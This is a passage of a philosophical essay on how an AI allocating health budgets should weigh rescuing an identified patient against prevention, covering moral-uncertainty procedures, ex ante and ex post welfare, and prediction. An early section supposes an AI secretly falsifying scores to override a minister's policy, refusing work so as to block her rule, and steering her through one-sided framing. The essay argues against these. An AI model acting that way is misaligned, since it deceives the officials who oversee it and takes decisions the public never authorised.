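Their criticism does apply to an AI that inferred its authority from approval. People tend to reward answers that feel right at the time, and choosing the patient probably feels right to many of them. But a panel that has discussed limits for three days has given a more considered answer than a thousand people clicking a button, and its answer would be better still if someone showed it the numbers.

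### Correcting, refusing and advising

Suppose a minister has set w = 3 and the AI has concluded that it should be 1. The AI could secretly override the exception by scoring the patient's treatment at 20 instead of 60, or by lowering its forecast of her survival until prevention scored higher. The minister would then wrongly believe the AI was following her policy.

More people might live as a result, but if the AI were wrong about ethics or the prevention programme, nobody would know to look for the mistake. Several health services might also use the same model, which could then change policy for millions of people who had never voted on the change.

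The AI can avoid the deception by openly telling the minister that it will not rank projects with w = 3 and returning the file to her. She keeps the choice if somebody else can do the work in time, but the patient has only weeks to live. If every application goes through the AI and no official can replace it, refusing to handle rescues has the same effect as setting w to 0, which is worse for the patient than the correction the AI wanted. Refusal makes more sense when the instruction is seriously unjust, such as a premium for one nationality, but even then a health service should have people ready to take over.

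The AI could instead apply w = 3, fund the treatment and advise the minister to change the rule. It might report that a hundred such rescues a year lose 3,000 QALYs and that setting w = 1 would avoid the loss. The minister could accept the advice, explain why she disagreed or ask the public. NICE already asks the public about such moral questions through its NICE Listens programme.

Limiting the AI to advice loses 30 QALYs each time the minister ignores it and a rescue goes ahead. Nothing would offset that loss if the AI were certainly right about ethics. But the minister cannot judge whether an AI is right by how confident it sounds, so a rule that let a correct AI overrule her would also let a confidently wrong one do so.

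Advice can also become a slower form of correction. If an AI always described the patient's treatment as "1.5 extra deaths" and never mentioned that the patient might have a stronger claim, it would be steering the minister without lying to her. To leave the decision with the minister, the AI must also give her the best case against its own recommendation.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic has written some of these distinctions into the constitution it released for its Claude models in January 2026. The company asks Claude to stay uncertain between moral theories and to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other. It also asks Claude to keep a strong default of behaving conventionally and respecting values that most people share, and to suspect its own reasoning if it leads to a conclusion that seriously conflicts with those values.

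It is unclear whether w = 1 is such a conclusion. Letting a named patient die to save money sounds like one, but health economists routinely recommend much the same thing. Anthropic is clearer about how Claude should disagree. Claude may object or decline, but it should not deceive or sabotage the people it works for, or pretend that deliberately weaker work is its best. It could therefore advise against the exception or refuse to apply it, but not silently correct for it.

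OpenAI puts more emphasis on who gave the instruction. The December 2025 version of its Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. A model must not adopt further goals of its own, such as acting as an enforcer of morality. If a user's request seems to conflict with the user's longer-term aims, the model can point this out and should then respect the user's decision. A model that followed these rules would apply the w it had been given and perhaps question it.

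Both companies focus mainly on the people who deploy and use their models, and those people may not have the public's permission either. A contractor could instruct a model to use w = 1 for a health service without telling the minister. The model would be following a legitimate customer's instructions, but the public would have had no more say than if the model had chosen w = 1 itself. To prevent this, the health service would have to control the setting and publish it.

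### Whose money the AI is spending

How much authority the AI needs, and from whom, also depends on where it works. In *Reconciling cost-effectiveness with the rule of rescue* (2015), Shepley Orr and Jonathan Wolff suggested an institutional division of moral labour, in which some institutions follow cost-effectiveness and others carry out rescues. A planning department might compare lifeboats with vaccines when it sets budgets, but a lifeboat crew should not make that comparison while somebody is drowning. Similarly, an AI that dispatched ambulances should not refuse to send one because the fuel money could buy vaccines.

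This is an attractive way to keep both practices, but it does not settle the £1 million example. Choosing between the patient and the programme is a budget decision, which suggests using cost-effectiveness, but it is also a decision about one dying person, which suggests rescue. Somebody has to decide which institution should handle her case. If the rescuers can always ask the planners for more money, the planners' limits do little to restrict spending.

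A public agency needs the clearest permission, because people have to pay taxes even if they disagree with how it spends them, and many patients have nowhere else to go. Its AI should use a w that an accountable official has published and people can challenge. If the official has not set one, the AI should ask for a decision instead of assuming w = 1 or following past practice.

A charity gets its permission from its purpose and from what it tells donors. If people gave £50,000 for one child's operation, its AI can't spend the money on malaria nets, however many more children the nets would save. If they gave to a fund that promised to save as many lives as possible, the operation would need the special justification. The charity can change its policy for future appeals more freely than a government can, as long as it tells donors before they give.

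An insurer is bound by its contracts. If the patient's policy covers the treatment, the insurer owes it to her, whatever the value of w. If the policy excludes it, paying anyway would spend other customers' premiums on something they had not agreed to. But customers often have little choice about the terms, since many Americans get their insurance through an employer. That is why Daniels and Sabin wrote about insurers in 1997. An insurer's AI could recommend a different exception for next year's policies, but it should not introduce one in the middle of a claim.

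A personal assistant has the simplest job. If a woman wants to give £500 of her own money towards a neighbour's operation, no one else is entitled to that money, even though someone elsewhere would benefit more. The assistant can tell her that a malaria charity would probably do more good with it, but if she still wants to help the neighbour, the assistant should send the money as she asked.

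## The case for hedging between moral theories

An official who has to set w may find several of these arguments partly convincing. She may suspect that people favour rescues mainly because of publicity and still think that someone facing certain death might have a special claim. An AI that sets its own objective could be just as unsure. Hedging means taking account of every moral view one finds credible when making a choice, instead of treating one view as certain.

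Credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Suppose the AI has credence p in a rescue view, on which a benefit counts k times as much if it comes from a rescue, and credence 1 − p in utilitarianism. The weight k is what a rescue would have if the rescue view were true, while w is the weight the AI actually uses. In the £1 million example, prevention scores 50 on both theories. The patient's treatment scores 20 on utilitarianism and 20k on the rescue view, which is 100 if k is 5 and 220 if k is 11. A useful test value for p is 0.3, roughly the official's credence in the debunking example.

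Hedging is easy when there is an option that every theory permits. The online essay *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism* gives the example of someone who is unsure whether eating meat is wrong and can avoid the risk by eating vegetables. The £1 million example has no such option, because each choice is wrong on one of the two views.

### Following the most credible theory

The simplest procedure, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to do what the theory with the highest credence recommends. At p = 0.3 that theory is utilitarianism, so the AI funds prevention. It switches to the patient once p passes 0.5. The AI never has to compare one theory's scores with another's.

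But the answer can depend on how one counts theories, as MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) point out in *Moral Uncertainty*. Suppose the AI has credence 0.4 in utilitarianism and 0.6 in the rescue view, with the 0.6 split equally between versions where k is 4, 5 and 6. All three versions favour the patient. But if they count as separate theories, utilitarianism has the highest credence, and the AI funds prevention despite being 60 per cent confident that this is wrong. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed treating two theories as one only if they will certainly never disagree in practice. That doesn't help here, because the versions with k = 4 and k = 5 would disagree about a programme that produced 90 QALYs.

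The AI could instead choose the option most likely to be right, which here is the treatment. This avoids the counting problem but still ignores how much is at stake. If k is 11, funding prevention loses 170 points on the rescue view, while treating the patient loses 30 on utilitarianism. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson, 2022) has since argued that following one's favourite theory can lead to a sequence of choices with lower expected moral value than the opposite choices.

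### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

An option's choiceworthiness on a moral theory is the strength of that theory's reasons for choosing it. To maximize expected choiceworthiness, the AI multiplies an option's choiceworthiness on each theory by its credence in that theory, adds the results and picks the option with the highest total. At p = 0.3 and k = 5, the treatment scores 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 44, so the AI chooses prevention, which scores 50. If k is 11, the treatment scores 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 220 = 80, so the AI treats the patient.

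If p is the AI's credence in the rescue view and k is the premium that view places on rescue, the treatment scores 20 × (1 + p(k − 1)). This is at least 50 when p(k − 1) is at least 1.5, which requires a credence of at least 0.375 if k is 5 and 0.15 if k is 11. The AI ends up using an ordinary rescue premium of w = 1 + p(k − 1). When p is 0.3, this premium is 2.2 if k is 5 and 4 if k is 11.

This procedure can also choose a compromise that is not the best option under any of the theories, which an AI that followed only its favourite theory would never do. Suppose a cheaper treatment would give the patient 14 QALYs for £500,000, leaving enough money for prevention that yields another 25. The combination scores 39 on utilitarianism and, if k is 5, 95 on the rescue view. At p = 0.3 its expected score is 55.8, higher than that of either original option.

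MacAskill and colleagues defend the procedure by comparing moral uncertainty with uncertainty about facts. They imagine a woman who is unsure whether chickens are persons, but can't tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding what to eat. Similarly, an official might not know whether she favors rescue because it reassures the public or because the patient has a stronger claim. If there were a 30 per cent chance that reassurance raised the treatment's total value to 100 QALYs, a maximizer would score the treatment at 44, as in the moral case. This is a good argument for treating the two kinds of doubt alike, provided the AI can put the theories' scores on one scale.

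### Giving theories equal influence

Variance normalization is for theories that have no common scale. For each theory, the AI subtracts the mean from the scores of the available options and divides by their standard deviation, so that every theory's scores have the same spread. It then weights the results by credence and adds them up as before. The reasoning is that a theory on which all options score the same has no influence on the choice, and the standard deviation measures how far a theory's scores are from being equal.

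Under utilitarianism, the treatment scores 20 and prevention scores 50. These scores have a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 15, so they normalize to −1 for the treatment and +1 for prevention. Under the rescue view with k = 5, the scores are 100 and 50, which normalize to +1 and −1. The normalized scores are the same when k = 11. If p is the credence in the rescue view, the treatment's total is p − (1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.5. With two options, each theory has only one gap between scores, and normalization makes that gap the same size for every theory, so the option favored by the more credible theory always has the higher total.

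Adding a third option can change the threshold, even if nobody would choose that option. If the AI could also leave the money unspent, which scores 0 on both theories, the threshold rises to about 0.54 when k is 5 and falls to about 0.45 when k is 11. An AI with a credence of 0.52 and k = 5 would therefore treat the patient if it had only the original two options, but not if it could also leave the money unspent.

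MacAskill and colleagues tentatively accept this kind of dependence, because nobody could work out a theory's spread over every conceivable option. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) average each theory's variance over the situations an agent meets, so the stakes affect the decision again. Suppose half of the AI's cases are like the £1 million example, and in the other half the patient would also gain 20 QALYs but the best alternative is worth only 25. If k is 5, the AI treats the first kind of patient when p is above 0.64 and the second when p is above about 0.17. This is more sensible, but the first patient's treatment now depends partly on what other cases the AI meets.

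### A parliament or a bargain

A moral parliament replaces adding scores with negotiation. Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006, and Newberry and Ord (2021) set it out in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each theory gets imaginary delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and a lottery gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. The lottery protects minorities, who would otherwise lose every vote. At p = 0.3 and without a deal, 30 of 100 delegates vote to treat the patient, so she has a 30 per cent chance of treatment.

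Delegates can also trade votes. Suppose k is 5 and they must decide about both patients, where treating the second means losing only 5 QALYs. If the rescue delegates give up the first patient in exchange for the second, both groups do better than they would by leaving both decisions to chance. Measured from each group's worst result, the deal raises the utilitarians' expected gain from 24.5 points to 30 and the rescue delegates' from 37.5 to 75. The AI would fund prevention in the first case and treatment in the second, as it would with a premium of 2.2.

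In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) use the Nash bargaining solution instead of voting. For each option, the AI calculates how much better the outcome is under each theory than if bargaining fails. It raises each gain to the power of its credence in that theory, multiplies the results and chooses the option with the highest product. If the money goes unspent when bargaining fails, the product is 20 × k^p for treatment and 50 for prevention, where p is the credence in the rescue view. If the AI must choose one of them outright, it chooses treatment when p is above about 0.57 for k = 5, or 0.38 for k = 11.

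The best deal depends heavily on what counts as failure. If failure means that each side gets its less favoured option, and the bargainers may use a lottery, the best deal gives the patient a chance of exactly p, whatever k is. An early version of the paper tentatively ranked expected choiceworthiness above bargaining. The published version leaves open whether bargaining is better than a form of expected choiceworthiness that compares theories by the structure of their scores.

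### Why the procedures disagree

| Procedure | Credence needed to treat the patient, k = 5 | Credence needed, k = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Most credible theory | above 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 0.375 | 0.15 |
| Variance normalization, two options | above 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Parliament, no trading | none: her chance is p | none: her chance is p |
| Bargain, money unspent if talks fail | about 0.57 | about 0.38 |

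The main disagreement is about how much k should count. Expected choiceworthiness counts it in full, so the rescue view can win with a low credence if the stakes are high enough on that view. My Favourite Theory doesn't use the scores, and variance normalization removes the effect of k when there are only two options. The Nash bargain compares ratios. If k is 5, treatment is twice as good as prevention on the rescue view, but prevention is 2.5 times as good as treatment on utilitarianism, so the rescue view needs more than half the credence to win.

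Expected choiceworthiness seems the best of these methods for this example because the setup already puts both theories on one scale. MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance normalization only when such a scale is missing. An AI that used variance normalization here would discard information about how much is at stake.

### Putting two theories on one scale

However, that common scale is an assumption. Counting a rescue five times as much as prevention sets the ratio between their values but not either value. The rescue view might give prevention the same value as utilitarianism does and give rescues a higher one. Or it might give rescues the same value and prevention a lower one, so that the treatment scores 20 and prevention 50/k.

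The rescue view recommends the same actions on both scales, but the choice of scale can change what a hedging AI does. On the second scale, if k is 5, an AI that maximizes expected choiceworthiness needs a credence of 0.75 in the rescue view to treat the patient, twice the original threshold. If k is 11, it needs 0.66. At p = 0.5, it would treat the patient on the first scale and fund prevention on the second.

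MacAskill and colleagues show how hard it can be to set the exchange rate, even between similar theories. They compare utilitarianism with a form of prioritarianism that values a life at the square root of its length. Nine more years of life are worth 9 on utilitarianism at any age. On prioritarianism, they are worth 1 for someone who has lived 16 years (√25 − √16) but only about half a unit for someone who has lived 64. Setting the exchange rate by assuming that the two theories agree about the value of saving a life therefore gives a different rate for each life.

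They still think many comparisons make sense. If two moral views differ on only one issue, the obvious approach is to assume that they agree about the stakes everywhere else. That supports the first scale for someone who sees the rescue view as utilitarianism with a bonus for people in danger. It fits a contractualist less well. She refuses to add up many people's small benefits, so she disagrees with utilitarians about prevention, and the second scale may represent her view better. An AI with some credence in both versions would have to divide p between them.

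### Theories with extreme stakes

If the rescue view only adds a bonus, a very large k can make up for a very small credence. At p = 0.01, the AI treats the patient once k reaches 151. On a strict view that puts her claim above any number of small benefits, k has no upper limit. If it used the first scale, an AI with a one-in-a-million credence in that view would have to let 2,500 people die to save her. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

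MacAskill and colleagues reply mainly that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, as when someone gives a tiny credence to an infinitely good heaven, and that nobody has a fully satisfactory solution. Infinite stakes can also leave the procedure with no answer, since the AI should give some credence to a view on which abandoning the 2,500 is infinitely wrong. They are probably right that the problem is general, but a health service that has to decide this month needs some way to limit its effect.

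One way to limit an extreme view's influence is to change the scale on which the theories are compared. If the strict view gives rescues the same value as utilitarianism does and gives prevention almost none, the AI needs a credence of at least 0.6 in the strict view to treat the patient in the £1 million example. Another way is to use a moral parliament, where a view with a credence of 0.01 has one delegate in a hundred, however extreme it is. Officials could also cap k, but they would then be deciding how strong the patient's claim can be. Frick allows well-being to outweigh that claim when enough lives are at stake, so an infinite k would misrepresent his view.

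### A premium in every case or a share of the budget

Even a small premium for rescue can lead to the same decision in every similar case, so an AI that hedges between two theories in its calculations can still follow only one of them in practice. Suppose a health service receives a hundred applications a year like the patient's, at £1 million each. With w = 2.2, it pays up to £44,000 per QALY for a rescue, so it rejects all hundred. If the treatments cost £40,000 per QALY, it would accept them all and spend none of that £100 million on prevention.

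The service could instead divide the money in proportion to credence, with £30 million for rescues and £70 million for prevention. It would then treat 30 of the original hundred patients and lose 900 QALYs. An AI that maximized expected choiceworthiness would spend everything on prevention, because that scores 5,000 points at k = 5, compared with 4,820 for the division. It would divide the budget only if further spending on rescues or prevention became less valuable, for example because good prevention programmes ran out.

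The Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a simpler case, in which a donor splits her earnings 60/40 between two theories that disagree only about which charity to support. Neither theory favours gambling, so a certain share is at least as good as a lottery with the same expected donation. For the same reason, the rescue delegates in a moral parliament might accept £30 million instead of a 30 per cent chance of £100 million. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) combines the two ideas by giving each theory a share of the agent's resources and then letting the theories' representatives bargain.

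Dividing a budget suits a private donor better than a health service. A charity cannot complain that a donor gave it only 40 per cent, but a health service that treats only 30 of 100 patients in the same position must justify that choice to the other 70. Choosing the 30 by lottery would at least be fair, but applying a premium would treat all 100 the same way, which is easier to defend.

### Machines that hedge

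Ecoffet and Lehman built some of the first agents that learned to act under moral uncertainty. Their agents moved around small grids based on the trolley problem and could let the trolley run on, switch it to another track or, in some versions, push a large man in front of it. The researchers scored each outcome under a utilitarian and a deontological theory, assigned a credence to each theory and trained agents by trial and error.

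In one method, each theory had a budget of votes and a separate learner that used them to get the best results for that theory. When there was only one decision to make, the agent followed the more credible theory however many people were on the track. It also never compromised, for example by switching the trolley onto two people when one theory favoured pushing the man and the other favoured doing nothing. With variance normalization, the agent took the number of people into account and found the compromise. But when the researchers added a "doomsday" action that was terrible on both theories, the agent often stopped switching the trolley and did nothing, though it never chose doomsday.

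These were toy problems, and the researchers had supplied all the moral judgements. Someone building a rescue allocator this way would still have to supply k. Later designs use language models to make some of these judgements. *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, cited in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025), has a language model rate actions under several moral theories and uses the combined ratings to help train the agent. This avoids writing scores by hand, but k becomes harder to find and challenge because it depends on how the language model rates rescues.

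Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that credences in moral theories should vary with the situation. For example, consequentialism assumes that an agent can predict the effects of its actions, but often the agent can't. They show that an AI with such credences can violate the weak Pareto principle, which forbids choosing an option when every theory prefers another. Suppose good and poor forecasts are equally common. Under utilitarianism, policy A is 10 points worse than policy B when forecasts are good and 20 points better when they are poor. Under the rescue view, A is 20 points better when forecasts are good and 10 points worse when they are poor. A is therefore 5 points better on average under both theories. But if the AI gives utilitarianism a credence of 0.9 when forecasts are good and 0.1 when they are poor, with the rest going to the rescue view, it favours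 B by 7 points, because it gives each theory the most weight when that theory ranks A below B.

Szabo and Modgil see this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within groups reverses when the groups are combined, and they blame aggregation methods that ignore context. For a rescue allocator, it may be simpler to keep p fixed and correct the forecasts. A utilitarian already has reason to expect less from a prevention programme with poor evidence. If the AI also lowers its credence in utilitarianism, it may count the same weakness twice.

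### Where the credences come from

A critic could say that hedging only moves the dispute from w to p and k. A designer who wants w = 3 can get it by choosing p = 0.5 and k = 5, or p = 0.2 and k = 11. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that credences could come from the designer's beliefs or a survey of the people affected. A survey would be fairer, but if 30 per cent of the public believe in a special claim to rescue, it doesn't follow that the claim has a 30 per cent chance of being right.

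This objection is partly correct, since no formula can determine how credible a moral theory is. But hedging can narrow the remaining dispute. If k is 5, anyone whose credence in the rescue view is between 0.0625 and 0.375 should fund prevention in the £1 million example and treat the second patient, whose rescue costs only 5 QALYs. An official at 0.1 and another at 0.35 disagree a good deal about ethics, but they have no reason to argue about either case. They also know that the first decision would change if an argument raised the credence above 0.375 or showed that k is higher than 5.

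The AI may also be unsure which procedure to use. At p = 0.4 and k = 5, expected choiceworthiness favours the patient, while My Favourite Theory favours prevention. If the AI hedges between procedures, it needs another procedure to do so, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues answer that every account of rational choice has to stop somewhere, and that even a rule allowing people to handle moral uncertainty however they like could be doubted. A public allocator can, in practice, stop at a procedure that officials choose and publish before the patient's application arrives, so that they can't pick whichever one gives the answer they already want.

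## Whether better prediction turns statistical lives into identified ones

Officials who choose a procedure before any patient applies don't know who the patient will be. This makes no difference to a utilitarian. But someone who gives priority to the worse off, or who compares people one at a time, may choose prevention before the patient is identified and rescue afterwards. A machine that predicts who will fall ill could change that choice again.

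### Judging prospects and judging outcomes

Suppose the future could turn out in several ways, called states. Let qₛ be the probability of state s, uᵢₛ the well-being of person i in that state, and φ a function that converts well-being into moral value. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, compares two ways of using φ:

- Ex ante welfare = Σᵢ φ(Σₛ qₛuᵢₛ)
- Ex post welfare = Σₛ qₛ Σᵢ φ(uᵢₛ)

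The ex ante formula averages each person's well-being across the states and then applies φ. The ex post formula applies φ to each person's well-being in each state, adds up the results within each state, and then averages the totals across states.

For a utilitarian, φ leaves well-being unchanged. Both formulas then reduce to ΣᵢΣₛ qₛuᵢₛ, since the order of adding doesn't matter. This result requires using the same probabilities for everyone. If two patients are each 90 per cent sure of getting the only dose of a drug worth 20 QALYs, their expectations add up to 36 QALYs, but the dose can produce only 20.

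A prioritarian uses a concave φ, which rises more slowly as well-being increases. If φ is the cube root and only future years count, treating the patient in the £1 million example is worth ∛20, or 2.71, because it raises them from about 0 QALYs to 20. If the prevention programme removes a 1 in 4,000 risk completely, it raises each of the 10,000 people from an expected 19.995 QALYs to 20. Ex ante, these gains are worth 2.26 in total, so treatment ranks higher. Ex post, each death averted is worth 2.71, so the expected 2.5 deaths averted are worth 6.79 and prevention ranks higher. The rankings differ only when priority to the worse off is fairly strong. With a square root, prevention ranks higher on both formulas, although its ex ante lead is 1.25 to 1, compared with 2.5 to 1 without priority weighting.

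### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's coin

The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that makes it hard to combine priority for the worse off with two other attractive ideas. The first is that society should maximize expected utility, as each rational person does. The second is the ex ante Pareto principle, which tells us to choose a policy if it gives everyone better prospects than the alternative. *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment* (Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2022) summarizes the result: anyone who accepts both ideas must rank policies by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities. The weights can differ between people, but a person's weight cannot go up because she falls ill. A rescue premium raises it for that reason, so its defender has to reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

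Peter Diamond gave a reason to do so in 1967, in an example that Fleurbaey restates. Either Ann gets a prize worth 4, or a coin toss decides whether she or Bob gets it. In both cases one of them gets 4 and the other gets 0, so utilitarians and anyone using the ex post formula are indifferent. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a chance. It also scores higher on the ex ante formula. With a cube root, the coin toss scores 2 × ∛2 = 2.52 and giving Ann the prize scores ∛4 = 1.59.

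But once Ann has won the toss, Bob's prospects are back to 0, and by the same formula it is better to toss again. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal replied that an evaluator can take the past into account and work out people's prospects at only one relevant time, so a single toss is enough. John Broome preferred counting having had a fair chance as part of how well each person does, which lets an ex post evaluator favour the coin too.

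### Deciding as if you knew

Fleurbaey objects that ex ante evaluation can approve a policy that is certain to turn out badly. Suppose climate change will either help people near the poles and hurt people in the tropics, or do the opposite, and either way the resulting distribution will be much worse than today's. If everyone's expected well-being stays the same, an ex ante egalitarian has to call the change harmless, even though she already knows she will regret it.

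In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) base a principle on the idea that if you know you would rank two options the same way whatever the full facts turned out to be, you should rank them that way now. In their example, two children are going blind, and a stranger can choose one of two medicines to give them both. The first leaves each child with a considerable impairment, rated 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The second leaves one child with full sight and the other with a severe impairment, rated 0.65, and each child is equally likely to be the one with full sight.

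The second medicine gives each child better prospects, at 0.825 against 0.8. But the stranger cares about the worse off, so she would choose the first medicine if she knew which child would end up at 0.65. Since she would do so whichever child it was, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think she should choose it without knowing. This is also a reply to Frick's argument that we can justify a risky vaccine to every family because it was best for their child on the information we had, since a parent with better information might have objected.

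Strictly applied, the principle doesn't settle the £1 million example. There is an 8 per cent chance that the programme would save nobody, and an allocator who knew it would save nobody would treat the patient. If the programme were certain to save at least two people, the principle would favour prevention. It seems odd for the choice to depend so much on whether a good result is certain or merely likely. Steuwer makes a similar complaint about theories that treat guaranteed harm as special, because a coin toss that is certain to harm somebody is no longer certain to do so if the coin might land on its edge and harm nobody. The ex post formula avoids the problem by averaging over the states, but it needs the stronger assumption that social value is an expected value.

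That formula also has a fault. Suppose Ann and Bob can either have 2 each for certain or bet on a coin that gives them both 4 or both 0. Each is indifferent, and neither option creates any inequality, yet the formula ranks the certain 2 higher when φ is concave. Fleurbaey therefore proposes finding, for each state, the level of well-being that would be as good as the actual distribution if everybody had it, and then maximizing the expected value of that level. For n people, the level is φ⁻¹((1/n) Σᵢ φ(uᵢ)). The bet is then as good as the certain 2.

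It also makes the correlation between risks matter. Suppose two people each face a 50 per cent chance of losing 20 QALYs, and use the cube root again. The expected loss in Fleurbaey's measure is 17.5 if exactly one of them is certain to die, 13.75 if their risks are independent, and 10 if they will live or die together. The expected number of deaths is one in all three cases. Steuwer would resist the difference, because a death is just as bad for the person who dies regardless of how many others die. But in a group as large as the one in the £1 million example, Fleurbaey's measure is nearly proportional to the number of deaths, so it favours prevention by about 2.5 to 1.

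Fleurbaey also admits that, on his measure, the value of a risk that only Ann takes can depend on how well off Bob is, even if nothing happens to Bob. An AI that used this measure consistently might need information about the lives of people its decision could not affect, including people who are already dead.

### January and June

Suppose that 10,000 residents are all healthy in January. They know that one of them will need the £1 million treatment in June, and each is equally likely to be that person. As before, a promise to pay for the treatment is worth 0.002 QALYs to each resident and prevention is worth 0.005, so everyone prefers prevention. By June, the patient has been identified, and if the money is still unspent, an allocator that satisfies the strongest individual claim will treat her.

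The totals have not changed since January, when everybody already knew that somebody would fall ill. The change of plan loses 30 QALYs, and in January every resident, including the future patient, would have wanted to rule it out. The ex ante formula with a cube root leads to the same reversal. A utilitarian or an ex post prioritarian would choose prevention both times.

A fixed rescue premium avoids the reversal but can violate the ex ante Pareto principle. With w = 3, the allocator would count each resident's 0.002 as 0.006 and choose the rescue policy even in January, when nobody wanted it. The same happens with any w above 2.5. Someone who sets w that high could reply that people value the promise for reasons QALYs leave out, but those reasons would then belong in each resident's prospects and may change what the residents want.

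### Whether to commit in advance

An AI could prevent the reversal by committing to prevention in January. The simplest way is to spend the money then. If some of it has to stay in reserve, the AI could follow a published rule against moving prevention money to a rescue in June. Epstein and Segal's reply to the repeated coin toss supports such a commitment, if people's prospects should be judged as of January. Before she fell ill, the patient had the same chance as everyone else and benefited from the safer policy.

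Johann Frick would object that every separate action has to be justifiable to each person at the time, a requirement he calls the Decomposition Test and Steuwer adopts. A scheme that picked a few people by lot for dangerous medical experiments might improve everybody's prospects, but experimenting on those people would still be wrong, even though they would have agreed to the lottery. By the same reasoning, the allocator cannot justify its decision to the patient in June by appealing to what she would have wanted in January.

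The comparison with experiments is only partly convincing, because the experimenters injure someone to benefit other people, whereas the allocator declines to help someone to protect others from the same fate. But the test does show that an advance commitment assumes everybody's prospects really were alike when the AI made it. If one resident had an inherited condition that gave her a 1 in 10 chance of becoming the patient, the promise of rescue was worth 2 QALYs to her in January, 400 times what prevention was worth, and she would never have agreed to the commitment.

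A sensible commitment should also let the AI change its decision in response to relevant new information. If the price of the treatment fell to £300,000 by June, it would cost £15,000 per QALY, and even a maximizer would want to pay for it. The AI only needs to promise that learning the patient's name won't change its decision.

### Four ways of not knowing who

Żuradzki distinguishes several situations that people describe with the term "statistical lives." In one, somebody already knows who the person is, as with the patient. In another, the person can be identified only afterwards. If the service treats the patient and two of the 10,000 then die, their families will know who they were. In a third, there is a fact about who the person is, but nobody can find it out. If the staff on the poisoned ward give all hundred patients the antidote, they save exactly one of them and may never learn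 which.

Żuradzki uses "statistical" in the strict sense only for a fourth kind of case, like Hare's vaccination campaign, where there is no fact about who would otherwise have died. Żuradzki knew of no psychological experiment that distinguished these cases, so the studies of identified victims cannot show whether people react to them differently.

The kind of case can depend on what the allocator does. If it refuses to fund a prevention programme, the people who die can be identified, whereas if it funds the programme, the survivors may never know that they needed it. Better prediction can move people from the second and third groups into the first, but not from the fourth.

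### As the predictions sharpen

Suppose a model can predict who would benefit from the prevention programme. It identifies ten people whose risk of death the programme would cut by 0.2 each. The programme would prevent the remaining 0.5 expected deaths among the other 9,990 people. Each of the ten then has an expected gain of 0.2 × 20 = 4 QALYs, compared with about 0.001 for everyone else.

Then suppose the model becomes nearly perfect. It identifies two people whose risk the programme would cut by 0.99 each and a third whose risk it would cut by 0.5. Everyone else together accounts for 0.02 expected deaths. The first two people each have an expected gain of 19.8 QALYs. The table assumes that the programme removes all of each person's risk and again uses the cube root for the ex ante and ex post scores.

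| What the allocator knows | Largest expected gain for one person (QALYs) | Total expected gain (QALYs) | Ex ante score | Ex post score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention, everyone at equal risk | 0.005 | 50 | 2.26 | 6.79 |
| Prevention, ten people singled out | 4 | 50 | 2.40 | 6.79 |
| Prevention, nearly perfect prediction | 19.8 | 50 | 4.84 | 6.79 |
| Treating the patient | 20 | 20 | 2.71 | 2.71 |

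The total stays at 50 throughout, so neither a utilitarian nor an ex post prioritarian has a reason to change her mind. But the patient's claim starts out 4,000 times as strong as anybody else's, falls to five times as strong when the model identifies the ten, and ends up almost equal to each of two other people's. A contractualist who decides between roughly equal complaints by counting the people who have them would then fund the prevention programme. The ex ante prioritarian switches too, because with little uncertainty left, people's prospects are nearly the same as their outcomes.

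An allocator that favours the patient because her risk is concentrated should expect good prediction to weaken her claim to priority. The people whom prevention would save were always going to lose as much without it as she would without rescue, and the model lets the allocator see this in advance.

Prediction could also help the patient by making prevention cheaper. If the programme costs £100 a head and can be limited to the ten people at high risk, it produces 40 QALYs for £1,000. An allocator with £1,001,000 could then protect all ten and treat the patient, gaining 60 QALYs instead of the 50 it would get by spending £1 million on the whole programme. Even a welfare maximizer would pay for the rescue, unless another programme could produce QALYs for £20,000 each. Targeting wouldn't save money on crash barriers or clean water, which cost about the same however few people need them.

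Better prediction could also narrow the disagreement over breast cancer screening. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force decided against recommending routine mammograms for women in their forties, because it judged that the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think the officials should have given more weight to the women who would end up worst off because nobody had found their cancer. But the recommendation already excluded women known to be at unusually high risk. A better model would identify more of these women and spare the rest unnecessary tests.

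### Whose knowledge counts

Suppose the model has identified the ten, but officials see only the programme's total benefit and the ten don't know they are at risk. Each person's expected gain from prevention is 0.005 QALYs based on what the officials know, but 4 QALYs based on the model's predictions. An allocator that compares individual claims has to decide which figure to use.

*Frege’s Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* shows that the difficulty can arise even for a single decision-maker. A doctor has one dose of medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. The receptionist tells her that Ms Smith has arrived and Ms Jones is running late. The doctor knows these are her two patients, but not which of them is Alice. A full dose is worth 10 to either patient and half a dose is worth 4. If she gives the full dose to whoever arrives first, the expected benefit is 5 each for Alice and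 Belinda, which is better than the 4 each would get if she split it. But Ms Smith would get 10 and Ms Jones nothing, so splitting the dose is better for Ms Jones.

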